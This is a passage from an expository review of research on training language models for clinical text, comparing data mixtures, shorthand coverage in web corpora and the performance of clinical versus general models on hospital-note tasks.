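A plausible explanation for why fresh general text works as a regulariser is that it discourages memorisation. A model trained only on a small corpus can reduce its training loss by memorising passages, and nothing in the next batch discourages this. In a mixture, most of each batch is new. Weight changes that help only with a memorised passage don't improve predictions on the new text and may make them worse, in which case later updates will tend to undo those changes. Changes that capture general patterns in language improve predictions on both the repeated and the new text. The mixture also spreads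 the repeats out. Even without general text, Chai and Xiong found that repeating the same portion many times in a row did far more harm than returning to it once per pass.

The law predicted the later part of a run well from the earlier part, explaining 95% of the weighted variation in loss for German and 88% for mathematics. Predictions for a model larger than any used in the fit were less accurate, at 65% and 73%. The law covers only runs in which the model has seen the whole target corpus at least once, so it cannot be used to estimate how well a model would do on German, or on hospital notes, after training on general text alone.

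In one set of experiments where the target was high-quality web text, enlarging the corpus by relaxing the quality threshold worked better over a long run than repeating the best documents. After 30 billion training tokens, repeating the top 1% of documents gave a loss of 2.80, while using a larger set from the top 10% gave 2.33. For a hospital, the equivalent might be to add notes from other departments or institutions before repeating its own notes many more times, provided the added notes are similar enough.

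### Adding domain text from the start

Most organisations with a small private corpus fine-tune a finished general model on it. In 2026, researchers at a data curation company tested whether it would be better to also include the corpus in pretraining. They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music, and mathematical proofs.

For each field, the researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. One was trained only on general text. In the others, 0.1% to 5% of the tokens came from the field's collection, which was repeated about 33 times at the highest share. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on that collection until more passes stopped reducing the loss on held-out text, so that too little fine-tuning would not explain differences between the models.

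| Field | Reduction in final loss | Pretraining needed to match 200 billion general tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 114 billion tokens | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion tokens | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion tokens | 23% |

The last column compares the 1-billion-parameter model whose early training included the field's text with a general model three times its size that was only fine-tuned on that text. Early mixing more than made up for the smaller size on proofs, nearly did so on music, and fell well short on chemistry.

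The reductions in loss were modest, but they carried over to tests, with gains of up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and 4 on music theory. The models with early exposure also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning, probably because they started closer to the target and needed smaller changes. Their loss on new text from the field rose less as they fitted the training text more closely, even when they had already been trained on that text dozens of times. Mixing some general text into the fine-tuning stage also reduced overfitting, but did not eliminate the advantage of early exposure.

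Early mixing helped more when the general corpus covered less of the field. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the researchers reduced the share of Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%, and the gain from including translation data early rose from about 2% to 5%. If hospital notes are similarly rare in web text, early mixing might help more with them than it did with chemistry.

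The benefit of early mixing also depended on corpus size. With 30 million tokens of music or fewer, it helped in short runs, but in longer ones the repeated text led to overfitting and the advantage shrank or disappeared. For the 30-million-token collection, starting with general text and adding music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. With 3 million tokens, even adding the music this late repeated it too much. The best share of music also fell as training grew longer, from 10% in runs under 30 billion tokens to 2% in runs beyond about 240 billion.

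The company has a commercial interest in these results, because they favour preparing a specialised corpus for pretraining over fine-tuning an existing model. It argues that a smaller model costs less to run, which eventually pays for the extra pretraining. The researchers estimate that this takes about 1 trillion tokens of use, enough to process the entire NYU archive 12 times. That may be realistic for a large company, but a single hospital might never reach it. The researchers also use a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens as the alternative, whereas a hospital can download general models that have had far more training.

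### Choosing the proportions

Since pretraining from scratch is out of reach for most organisations, the more common question is how much general text to include in continued pretraining. More domain text improves performance in the field, but the model may lose general abilities. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, proposed a formula that predicts both effects. With *h* again as the domain's share of the training text, the loss on the domain is:

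L = E + A / N^α + B × h^η / D^β + C / (h + ε)^γ

The first two terms are the same as in the Chinchilla formula. Because of the factor h^η in the third term, a longer run lowers the loss more when a larger share of its text comes from the domain. The last term shrinks as the domain's share grows, and the small constant ε keeps this term finite when the mixture contains no domain text. A second formula of the same form predicts the loss on general text from the share of general text.

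To use the law, a developer trains small models on a few different mixtures, fits both formulas and decides how much general ability to give up. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, gives the usual rule, which is to choose the mixture with the lowest predicted domain loss among those that raise the general loss by no more than a chosen percentage.

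Que and colleagues fitted the law to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion, 1.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, using nine mixtures in each of six fields: code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. It explained more than 97% of the variation in loss. They also developed a version for new fields, which adds a measure of how easily a model learns the field's text. A developer can estimate this measure from the loss at the start of training and how quickly the loss falls, using about 1% of the usual training compute.

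The law is of limited use for low-data domains because the team had enough text in every field, including medicine. Under the law, a larger domain share always lowers the domain loss, so the only reason to include general text is to protect general abilities. With a small corpus, a larger share also means more repetition, and general text becomes useful for the domain itself. A hospital that applied the law to a few million notes could set the share of notes far too high.

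Laws for pretraining mixtures have had the same problem. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, extended the Chinchilla formula to any number of sources by making the minimum loss depend on their shares:

L = E + 1 / (Σ Cᵢ × hᵢ^γᵢ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

Each source *i* has its own share and its own fitted constants, which reflect how much it helps with the target text. In this version, the best mixture is the same for models of every size. A more flexible version lets the shares affect the other two terms, so the best mixture can change with scale. When fitted to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, both versions predicted the losses of 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on web pages, books, code and scientific papers with average errors of about 0.3% to 2.5%.

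That accuracy depends on every source being plentiful. Sedova and colleagues tested a formula based on this work that counts repeated tokens as if they were new. Compared with the best mixture for each run, the mixture it recommended typically wasted 88% of the training tokens, against 26% for the law that discounts repetition. That law is therefore still only a rough guide, but ignoring repetition can make a long run little better than a short one.

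*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes more recent laws that combine model size, amount of text and mixture in a single formula, and one that allows for pairs of sources that help or interfere with each other. Such interactions could matter in medicine, for example if journal articles made hospital notes easier to learn from. A useful law for clinical text would need to include both these interactions and the drawbacks of repeating text.

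### General text as a complement to domain text

These experiments suggest that a small domain corpus is most useful when combined with a large general one, whereas the argument from scale is framed as a choice between them. A specialised model trained on both loses little of the advantage of scale, because domain text can be a very small share of its training data. Twenty passes through MIMIC would total 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

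It is uncertain whether 20 passes would be right for a model as large as Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters. The limits on repetition come from mixture experiments with models of at most 805 million parameters, or 3 billion in the data-curation company's experiments, and larger models overfit sooner on the same amount of unique text. Training longer on general text has the opposite effect. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the longest German runs, but Olmo 3 has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in that study.

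The choice of text also limits these experiments, because German web pages, proofs and music may differ from general English text in very different ways than ward shorthand does. Hospital staff also copy passages from earlier notes into new ones, so a corpus of 2 billion tokens may hold less distinct information than its size suggests, and a model may train on some passages many times in a single pass.

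Most of these studies also judged models mainly by their loss on held-out text, which does not show how many passes over patient records would be safe. Repetition encourages memorisation, so a hospital might choose to stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum.

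## Counts of clinical language in general training corpora

Privacy law keeps hospital archives off the public web, so general corpora should contain almost no patient records. Yet general models can interpret much of a ward note. They must have learned clinical language from other material, which researchers can search for in the corpora that developers have published. Counts of this material matter to the second premise of the argument from scale, that learning from general text carries over to a specialist field, because some of what looks like transfer may come from medical text already in the corpus.

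### The medical share of web text

Estimates of the medical share of English training corpora range from about 2% to 7%, mostly because researchers define medical text differently. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained a classifier to sort web pages by topic and applied it to 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl. Health pages made up 6.5%, but this category includes wellness, nutrition and veterinary science. Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, filtered SlimPajama, a corpus of web pages, books and code. They kept only documents that their classifier rated at least 80% likely to be medical, which left 25.1 billion tokens, or 4% of the corpus.

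The strictest definition gives the lowest share. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a 24-trillion-token web corpus labeled by subject and quality. Filtering it for scientific medical pages that show reasoning and are technically correct leaves 433 billion tokens, or 1.8%. That is still more than five times the size of the NYU archive and over 200 times the size of MIMIC, though the text is scientific writing, not ward notes.

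General and medical training therefore differ only in degree, and an ordinary quality filter can change how much they differ. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter for educational pages, raised the health share from 6.5% to 14.3%.

Essential-Web tested the effect of a higher share of medical text. It trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then on 80 billion more from one of several sources. The model averaged 37.2% on five sets of medical questions when the added tokens were general text, and 37.0% when they came from a 433-billion-token medical selection. The general text had already passed a filter that favours explanatory writing. Applying the same filter to the medical pages raised the average to 40.4%, so medical text helped only once its quality matched that of the general text.

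Medical web pages can also replace specially collected medical text. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small French models from scratch on different sources, using the same computation for each. On seven biomedical and clinical tasks, unfiltered medical web pages did about as well as an established medical corpus and better than translated journal text. Selecting pages dense in medical terms improved the results further. Medical pages made up less than 10% of each of the three web corpora they searched.

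### How recall depends on the number of documents

A large share of medical text in a corpus does not guarantee that a model knows any particular fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall of a fact depends on the number of relevant documents. For large sets of trivia questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same corpora.

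The open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could consult a background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder. The document counts are approximate, since in a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some useful information.

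Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the recall by training a model on C4, deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, and training a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first had rarely answered those correctly either.

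Larger models recalled more rare facts, but recall improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They also doubted that more text would help much, because separately collected corpora mostly covered the same facts. These forecasts are based on models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so they are weak evidence about models trained on a hundred times as much.

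*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) traces models' medical errors mainly to rare terms, measuring rarity by the number of mentions in the journal database PubMed. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

### Counting documents that explain shorthand

Jia and colleagues adapted the method to clinical shorthand. Abbreviations are harder to count than names, because a search for "CA" in the sense of cancer also returns pages about California. They therefore made two estimates for each abbreviation:

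1. They counted the documents that contain both the abbreviation and its full form. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read up to 500 of these and judged how many used the abbreviation in the clinical sense. Multiplying the count by that fraction gives the estimate. If 40,000 documents contained both forms and 300 of 500 sampled documents qualified, the estimate would be 24,000.
2. They counted all documents containing the abbreviation, with or without the full form, and scaled the number in the same way. This includes pages where only the context reveals the meaning.

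They compared the larger of the two estimates with the abbreviation's count in MIMIC-IV discharge notes. The version of Dolma they searched has 2.3 trillion tokens.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Informative documents in C4 | Informative documents in Dolma | Uses in MIMIC-IV notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 0 | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 0 | 12 | 10,766 |
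| ppx | prophylaxis | 44 | 594 | 20,231 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 193 | 875 | 179,351 |
| PRN | as needed | 31,815 | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 44,439 | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 29,267 | 204,479 | 1,824 |

"GBM" (glioblastoma, a brain cancer) is common online because the disease is heavily researched, even though the term is fairly rare in the notes. "AVSS" means that a patient has no fever and normal vital signs, which staff write constantly but hardly anyone else needs to write. Across all 100 items in the study, the rank correlation between the Dolma counts and the hospital counts was only 0.15 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), which could easily be due to chance.

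A larger corpus contains more of this shorthand, but the increase varies by term. Dolma has about 15 times as many tokens as C4. It has 13.5 times as many informative documents for "ppx", 4.5 times as many for "EOMI" and 2.5 times as many for "AFIB". If document counts grew in proportion to the number of tokens, a corpus the size of DeepSeek's would contain about 170 documents for "AVSS" and about 14 for "HKS". Under the separate-skills theory, a model might be able to learn a term from 170 documents but not from 14.

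### How well models understand the shorthand

The 100 items make up MedLingo, a test that Jia and colleagues built from 3,317 discharge notes. Each question gives a little clinical context and asks what an abbreviation or other jargon means. An older test, CASI, uses longer excerpts from notes, and these excerpts sometimes spell out the answer.

| Model | Pretraining corpus | Correct on MedLingo |
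|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | C4 | 38% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | Dolma | 54% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | RedPajama | 54% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | RedPajama | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Undisclosed | 64% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Undisclosed | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 96% |

Flan-T5, the model with the smallest known corpus, did worst. This fits the argument from scale, but its design also differs from that of the other models. OLMo and the smallest LLaMA had the same score, although Dolma has almost twice as many tokens as RedPajama. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little.

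The effect of model size is clearer, because the LLaMA models share a corpus. On CASI, the two smaller models never recognised "AMA" as "advanced maternal age", for which the team estimated 844 informative documents. The 33-billion-parameter model recognised it 77% of the time and the 65-billion-parameter model 94%. Larger models can evidently learn an abbreviation from fewer examples, so some of the benefit of scale doesn't require more clinical text.

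Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model tested on "AVSS" that got it right. The 2024 model scored 96% on MedLingo, so the benchmark is of little use for distinguishing between current models.

Jia and colleagues also tested models that other teams had adapted to medicine. Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers continued pretraining on MIMIC hospital notes and journal articles, showed the largest gain, scoring 84% compared with 61% for its base model. It matched Llama 3.3, which has five times as many parameters. However, MedLingo and MIMIC both come from the same hospital's notes, so the gain might be smaller on another hospital's shorthand.

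Training on text without hospital notes helped less. Meditron, which was adapted from Llama 2 using journal articles and clinical guidelines, improved from 73% to 81% at 70 billion parameters. Me-LLaMA also started from Llama 2. OpenBioLLM started from the newer Llama 3, and its biomedical training did not improve the 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 83% to 80%. Newer general models may already have learned what such training provides, but the different results could also come from differences in the adapted models' data and methods.

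### Websites that supply the knowledge

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify up to 100 Dolma documents for each item to find out where the explanations come from. For MedLingo, a median of 33% of the documents came from research papers. The medians were 5% or 6% each for commercial health sites, medical encyclopaedias and personal blogs, and 2% each for patient forums and clinician forums.

Abbreviations varied widely around these medians. Research papers supplied 96% of the documents for "DLP" (dyslipidemia, or abnormal blood fats), while patient forums supplied 61% of those for "Abx" (antibiotics). Medical dictionaries and encyclopaedias supplied almost half of those for "EOMI". A developer who adds only journal articles to a corpus would therefore miss many of the sources in which people explain ward language.

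Quality filters could have the same effect. The educational filter that more than doubled the health share in Wettig and colleagues' corpus also reduced comment sections and discussion forums from 8.3% of the text to 4.4%. The filter could give a model more medical knowledge while removing pages that explain "Abx", although neither study tested this.

The less formal sites also spread false medical claims. Jia and colleagues searched for 12 disputed claims and classified a sample of the documents mentioning each one. Among Dolma documents that took a side on whether vaccines cause autism, 31% supported the claim, which corresponds to roughly 46,000 documents. For the claim that fluoride causes cancer, the share was 61%. Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, blogs and news articles.

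When asked directly whether there was evidence for a claim, four general models supported it in 10% of their answers. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?", the figure rose to 31%. Medically adapted models did no better overall, at 17% and 27% respectively. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers slightly better than the number of such documents did, but both relationships were weak across the 12 claims.

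A separate experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), gives stronger evidence that false documents can cause false answers. Researchers planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount produced harmful models, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Removing blogs and commercial sites would reduce this risk, but it would also remove some of the shorthand. For example, blogs account for 36% of the documents that explain "trach" (tracheotomy).

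### Whether frequency explains the results

On CASI, the rank correlation between the estimated document counts and accuracy was fairly strong, at 0.56 to 0.72 depending on the model and corpus. Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern on MedLingo. But a model's accuracy was no more closely related to counts from its own corpus than to counts from others. For the smallest LLaMA, accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with counts from RedPajama, a reconstruction of the model's training data, and 0.64 with counts from Dolma. The heavy overlap between the corpora may fully explain this, but the counts could also reflect how well known a term is or how easy its meaning is to guess.

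The C4 retraining experiment shows that removing documents can remove knowledge, but it used trivia questions, and Jia and colleagues did not repeat it with shorthand. They also found many duplicate and low-quality pages, so 500 documents may contain far fewer independent explanations.

Rarity may affect performance in ways that document counts do not capture. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a performance gap of 0.159 between less rare and extremely rare diseases. The gap was still 0.151 when the comparison included only diseases with similar numbers of cases in the study's collection. The researchers used case numbers as a proxy for how often a disease appeared in pretraining, which they could not measure, so they do not claim to have separated the effect of rarity from that of pretraining frequency.

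Outsiders cannot make these counts for leading commercial models. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose what was in the training data, and disclosure is becoming less common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on "AVSS" might therefore come from a larger web corpus, from better learning of rare terms, or from clinical text that is not on the web and that its developer obtained privately, for example through a license.

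## Models trained on hospital notes compared with general models

General models learn some clinical language from the web, but document counts cannot show whether that is enough for work on real notes. A more direct test is to fine-tune a general model and a clinical one on the same labelled examples and compare their scores. Such tests are also relevant to the fourth premise of the argument from scale, because they measure task performance instead of loss.

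### Pairs of models with the same design

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* tested whether large general models had made clinical ones unnecessary. Lehman and colleagues compared 12 models, with 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks built from MIMIC notes:

- MedNLI pairs a sentence from a note with a statement written by a doctor. The model decides whether the statement follows from the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
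- RadQA consists of doctors' questions about radiology reports. The model picks out the passage that answers each question, if there is one.
- CLIP uses discharge summaries. The model marks the sentences that contain follow-up information, such as an appointment or a medication instruction, with up to seven labels for each sentence.

MedNLI uses accuracy as its score. The other two tasks use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. The CLIP figures below are macro F1, which averages F1 across labels and counts rare labels as much as common ones.

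The cleanest comparisons are within the T5 family, where the models share a design:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | General | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| Clinical-T5-Base-Ckpt | 220 million | General, then clinical | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.605 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | Clinical | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | General | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
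| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Clinical | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |

The clinical models scored higher than general models of the same size on every task. Clinical-T5-Base also scored slightly higher than T5-Large, which is 3.5 times its size, although T5-Large matched the exact wording of the RadQA answers slightly more often. T5-XL, which is 13.5 times the size of Clinical-T5-Base, scored higher than it on MedNLI and RadQA but lower on CLIP. Each score is an average of only three fine-tuning runs, so the smallest differences are weak evidence.

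The clinical and general models in the T5 pairs had processed similar numbers of tokens, so these results did not test clinical text against a much larger general corpus, though people often cite them as evidence that clinical text beats scale. If the 2023 law for repeated tokens applies here, the clinical models' 20 or so passes through MIMIC were equivalent to about 24 billion fresh tokens, compared with 34 billion for the general models, so the clinical models may have had slightly less to learn from. Olmo 3's general corpus is more than 170 times as large as the text T5 processed.

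When the paired models were trained on similar amounts of text, pretraining on notes improved results on these tasks about as much as making the model 3.5 times larger.

Two features of the setup may have helped the clinical models. The versions trained from scratch had a tokenizer built from hospital notes, whereas T5's tokenizer splits the same notes into about 12% more tokens. All three tasks also came from the Boston hospital that supplied the pretraining notes, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere.

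### Clinical models with longer training

Lehman and colleagues also tested three encoders with 345 million parameters each. An encoder reads the words on both sides of each token and is better suited to labelling text than writing it. These three had processed around 50 times as much text as the T5 models. The table also includes PubMedGPT, a larger model trained only on biomedical text.

| Model | Tokens processed in pretraining | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
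|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 2.2 trillion general | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 2.04 trillion biomedical, 65 billion clinical | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| GatorTron | 1.57 trillion clinical, 92 billion biomedical, 40 billion general | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.690 |
| PubMedGPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 300 billion biomedical | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.666 |

RoBERTa-Large had processed slightly more text than either clinical model but performed worse than both on all three tasks. The total amount of training therefore cannot explain the clinical models' lead.

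The amount of clinical text does not explain the ranking either. Notes made up only 3% of the tokens that BioClinRoBERTa processed, and GatorTron processed 24 times as many clinical tokens without doing better. This fits the mixture experiments, in which a small share of domain text was often enough. But BioClinRoBERTa's notes came only from MIMIC, the same source as the tests, while GatorTron's came from both MIMIC and the University of Florida's hospitals. The two models also had different training objectives.

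PubMedGPT did well on the US medical licensing exam, scoring 10 points higher than GatorTron. But GatorTron scored higher on the three tasks above, with about an eighth of the parameters. The exception was CLIP under another version of F1, which gives common labels more weight. There, PubMedGPT had the best score of any model. Knowing medicine and reading notes therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

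GatorTron's training has also proved useful on notes about animals. Boguslav, Kiehl and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records*, fine-tuned 13 models on records of 246,473 visits to a veterinary hospital in Colorado. Staff had chosen the diagnoses for each visit by hand from a list of 7,739 codes.

GatorTron did best, with an F1 of 0.769 (weighted by how common each code was) and exactly the right set of codes for 52% of visits. It beat VetBERT and PetBERT, two models pretrained on veterinary records. However, Boguslav and colleagues report that general models achieved comparable results, and they link the best scores to model size and plentiful labels as well as clinical pretraining.

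### Prompted GPT-3 and the value of labels

Lehman and colleagues tried about 10 to 20 different prompts for GPT-3 and for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter general model trained to follow instructions. Their most quoted result is for GPT-3, which scored 0.805 on MedNLI, 0.619 on RadQA and 0.146 on CLIP. GatorTron beat it by wide margins, although GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters.

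However, models did not need clinical pretraining to beat GPT-3. T5-Base, the smallest general model in the study, also beat it on all three tasks after fine-tuning. The labeled data used for fine-tuning must therefore account for much of the gap.

CLIP shows why labels can matter so much. The dataset splits discharge summaries into very short pieces, so a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" can count as its own sentence. If important follow-up information comes next, the heading gets the same label as the sentence after it. A model can learn this rule from examples but is unlikely to infer it from an instruction. Some label names are also vague, such as "Other Appointment Related Instructions".

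Lehman and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels. GPT-3 beat the specialised clinical models only on RadQA, and only when those models had 1% of the labels (49 question-and-answer pairs). On MedNLI, GatorTron and BioClinRoBERTa stayed ahead of GPT-3 at every level. On CLIP, five labelled discharge summaries were enough for every fine-tuned model to beat GPT-3.

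These runs also compared clinical and non-clinical pretraining at each level. On RadQA and CLIP, the clinical models' lead was largest with 5% or 10% of the labels and shrank as labels were added. Pretraining on notes therefore seems to reduce the number of labels a model needs, which matters in medicine because labelling usually takes a clinician's time.

### When a small clinical model pays for itself

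Pretraining a clinical model is expensive, but a smaller model costs less each time the hospital uses it. Lehman and colleagues calculated how much text a hospital must process before the savings cover the initial cost. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and use takes about 2. Leaving out fine-tuning, the break-even point is

tokens of use = 3 × P_clinical × T / (1.12 × P_general − P_clinical)

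*P* is the number of parameters in each model, and *T* is the number of tokens used to pretrain the clinical model. The factor of 1.12 accounts for the extra tokens that a general tokenizer produces.

For Clinical-T5-Large (770 million parameters, 38 billion pretraining tokens) and T5-XL (3 billion parameters), the formula gives a break-even point of about 34 billion tokens, or 39 billion without the tokenizer factor. The paper's own figure is about 40 billion. The University of Florida's health system produces roughly 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so a model that processed each note once for a single task would make up for its pretraining compute in about two and a half years. Using the model for several tasks, or on years of old notes, would shorten that.

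The result depends almost entirely on the size of the general model the hospital would otherwise need. If a general model of the same size did equally well, the clinical model would save only the 12% difference in token counts. It would then take about 950 billion tokens, or more than 60 years of Florida's notes, to break even. T5-XL was a reasonable alternative in 2023, but developers have since released small general models trained on far more text, so the calculation needs repeating with one of those.

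### Predicting what happens to patients

Jiang and colleagues trained NYU's Lang1 models from scratch, in versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. These models can be tested against general models pretrained on trillions of tokens.

Lang1 was trained on both web text and hospital notes. Web text made up 89% of its corpus, but the two sources were sampled equally during training. The main 1-billion-parameter model processed about 315 billion tokens. Roughly half came from hospital notes, equivalent to two passes through the archive of notes.

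The team built a benchmark of five predictions from notes written at admission or discharge:

- whether the patient will return within 30 days
- whether the patient will die in hospital
- how long the stay will last
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is, in five bands
- whether the insurer will deny the claim

The test notes date from 2024, after all the pretraining notes. The scores are AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

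| Model | Adaptation | Mean AUC | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompting | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters | Prompting | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | Light fine-tuning | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Fine-tuning, as reported in 2026 | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| Lang1, 1 billion | Fine-tuning | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |

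Prompted general models did poorly on every task except predicting deaths in hospital. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 on that task, close to Lang1's 0.959, but no higher than 0.711 on any other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that signs of approaching death in a note resemble those in published case reports, which general corpora contain. GPT-4o scored close to chance on average, though its scores are less precise because the team had to estimate its probabilities from ten sampled answers per case. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

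The reported lead over the fine-tuned Llama is misleadingly large. In the 2025 version of the study, Jiang and colleagues published scores for models fine-tuned on one task at a time and on all five together. Llama's scores after joint fine-tuning ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, which matches the 2026 figures in the table. Fine-tuned separately, it did much better:

| Task | Lang1, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
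|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Death in hospital | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Length of stay | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Chronic illness | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Insurance denial | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The average lead is then between 0.02 and 0.03 rather than 0.13. Llama 3.2 was pretrained on 9 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as Lang1 had processed. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the argument from scale directly. The much larger general corpus nearly made up for the lack of hospital notes. Lang1 had a clearer advantage when one model handled all five tasks. Joint fine-tuning lowered its average by 0.004, compared with 0.104 for Llama.

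In the comparison with a general model 70 times larger, the tuning method may have held the larger model back. The team did not have enough memory to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model fully, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They added these matrices to only two parts of each attention layer, the component that relates tokens to one another. The resulting model averaged 0.805, below the roughly 0.83 of the fully fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters.

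Lang1's developers also chose the tasks. They picked outcomes that matter for running a hospital and that they believed web text covers poorly, which is where a general model is likely to be weakest. For fine-tuning, they cut each note to its first 512 tokens to match an earlier NYU model. Using the full notes made no significant difference for prompted models, but they did not test this for fine-tuned models. Outside researchers cannot rerun the comparison because the notes are private, though the team plans a service that would let trusted researchers submit models for testing.

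### Fewer labels and a different hospital

Lang1's advantage was larger when labels were scarce. The team fine-tuned models to predict readmission with between 100 and 362,259 labelled notes. With few labels, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat both Llama 3.2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

Jiang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.2 that had continued pretraining on published biomedical text, and Lang1 still beat it at every number of labels. The difference was largest with 100 labels, at 0.179.

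The team also tested readmission predictions on MIMIC-III notes from Boston. Lang1's pretraining notes all came from New York, so this test shows whether what the model learned applies to another health system.

| Fine-tuning data | Lang1, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.455 |
| NYU notes | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| MIMIC-III notes | 0.677 | 0.583 |

Lang1 led by 0.056 after fine-tuning on NYU notes and by 0.094 after fine-tuning on the Boston notes, so its advantage was at least as large when the fine-tuning notes came from outside NYU. Llama did better with NYU labels than with Boston labels, apparently because there were about ten times as many NYU labels. When Jiang and colleagues cut the NYU set to the size of the Boston set, Llama's results with the two were similar.

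Training the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices. Starting from an existing general model is cheaper, but in the Lang1 experiments, improvement levelled off sooner with this approach. The benefit of starting from a general model also varied by task.

### Languages with very little clinical text

In languages other than English, clinical corpora can be hundreds of times smaller than general ones. If the amount of training text determined which model performed better, general models should easily outperform models trained on hospital notes in those languages.

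*Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a Japanese comparison by Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), comes close to testing this. The team had only 0.56 gigabytes of medical text, nearly all of it clinical documents such as discharge summaries. They trained one encoder on this text alone, for up to 60 passes. They compared it with a general encoder of the same basic design, trained on 362 gigabytes of text (about 650 times as much), and with a third model made by continuing the general encoder's pretraining on the medical text.

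The task was to mark the diseases, symptoms and findings that matter for a diagnosis in about 20,000 case reports. The text to be marked was often long, such as a full sentence about a raised antibody level.

| Pretraining text | F1 on case reports | F1 on the small public test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, 0.56 GB | 0.758 | 0.788 |
| General, 362 GB | 0.755 | 0.794 |
| General, then medical | 0.757 | 0.788 |

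The models are effectively tied on case reports, since the differences in score are smaller than the uncertainty in the labels. The public test has only 100 documents, and the general model's slight lead there is well within the variation between runs. The tie is a poor result for such a large general corpus, but it does not show that clinical text is better for training. The case reports were abstracts prepared for medical meetings, so they contain much less shorthand than ward notes.

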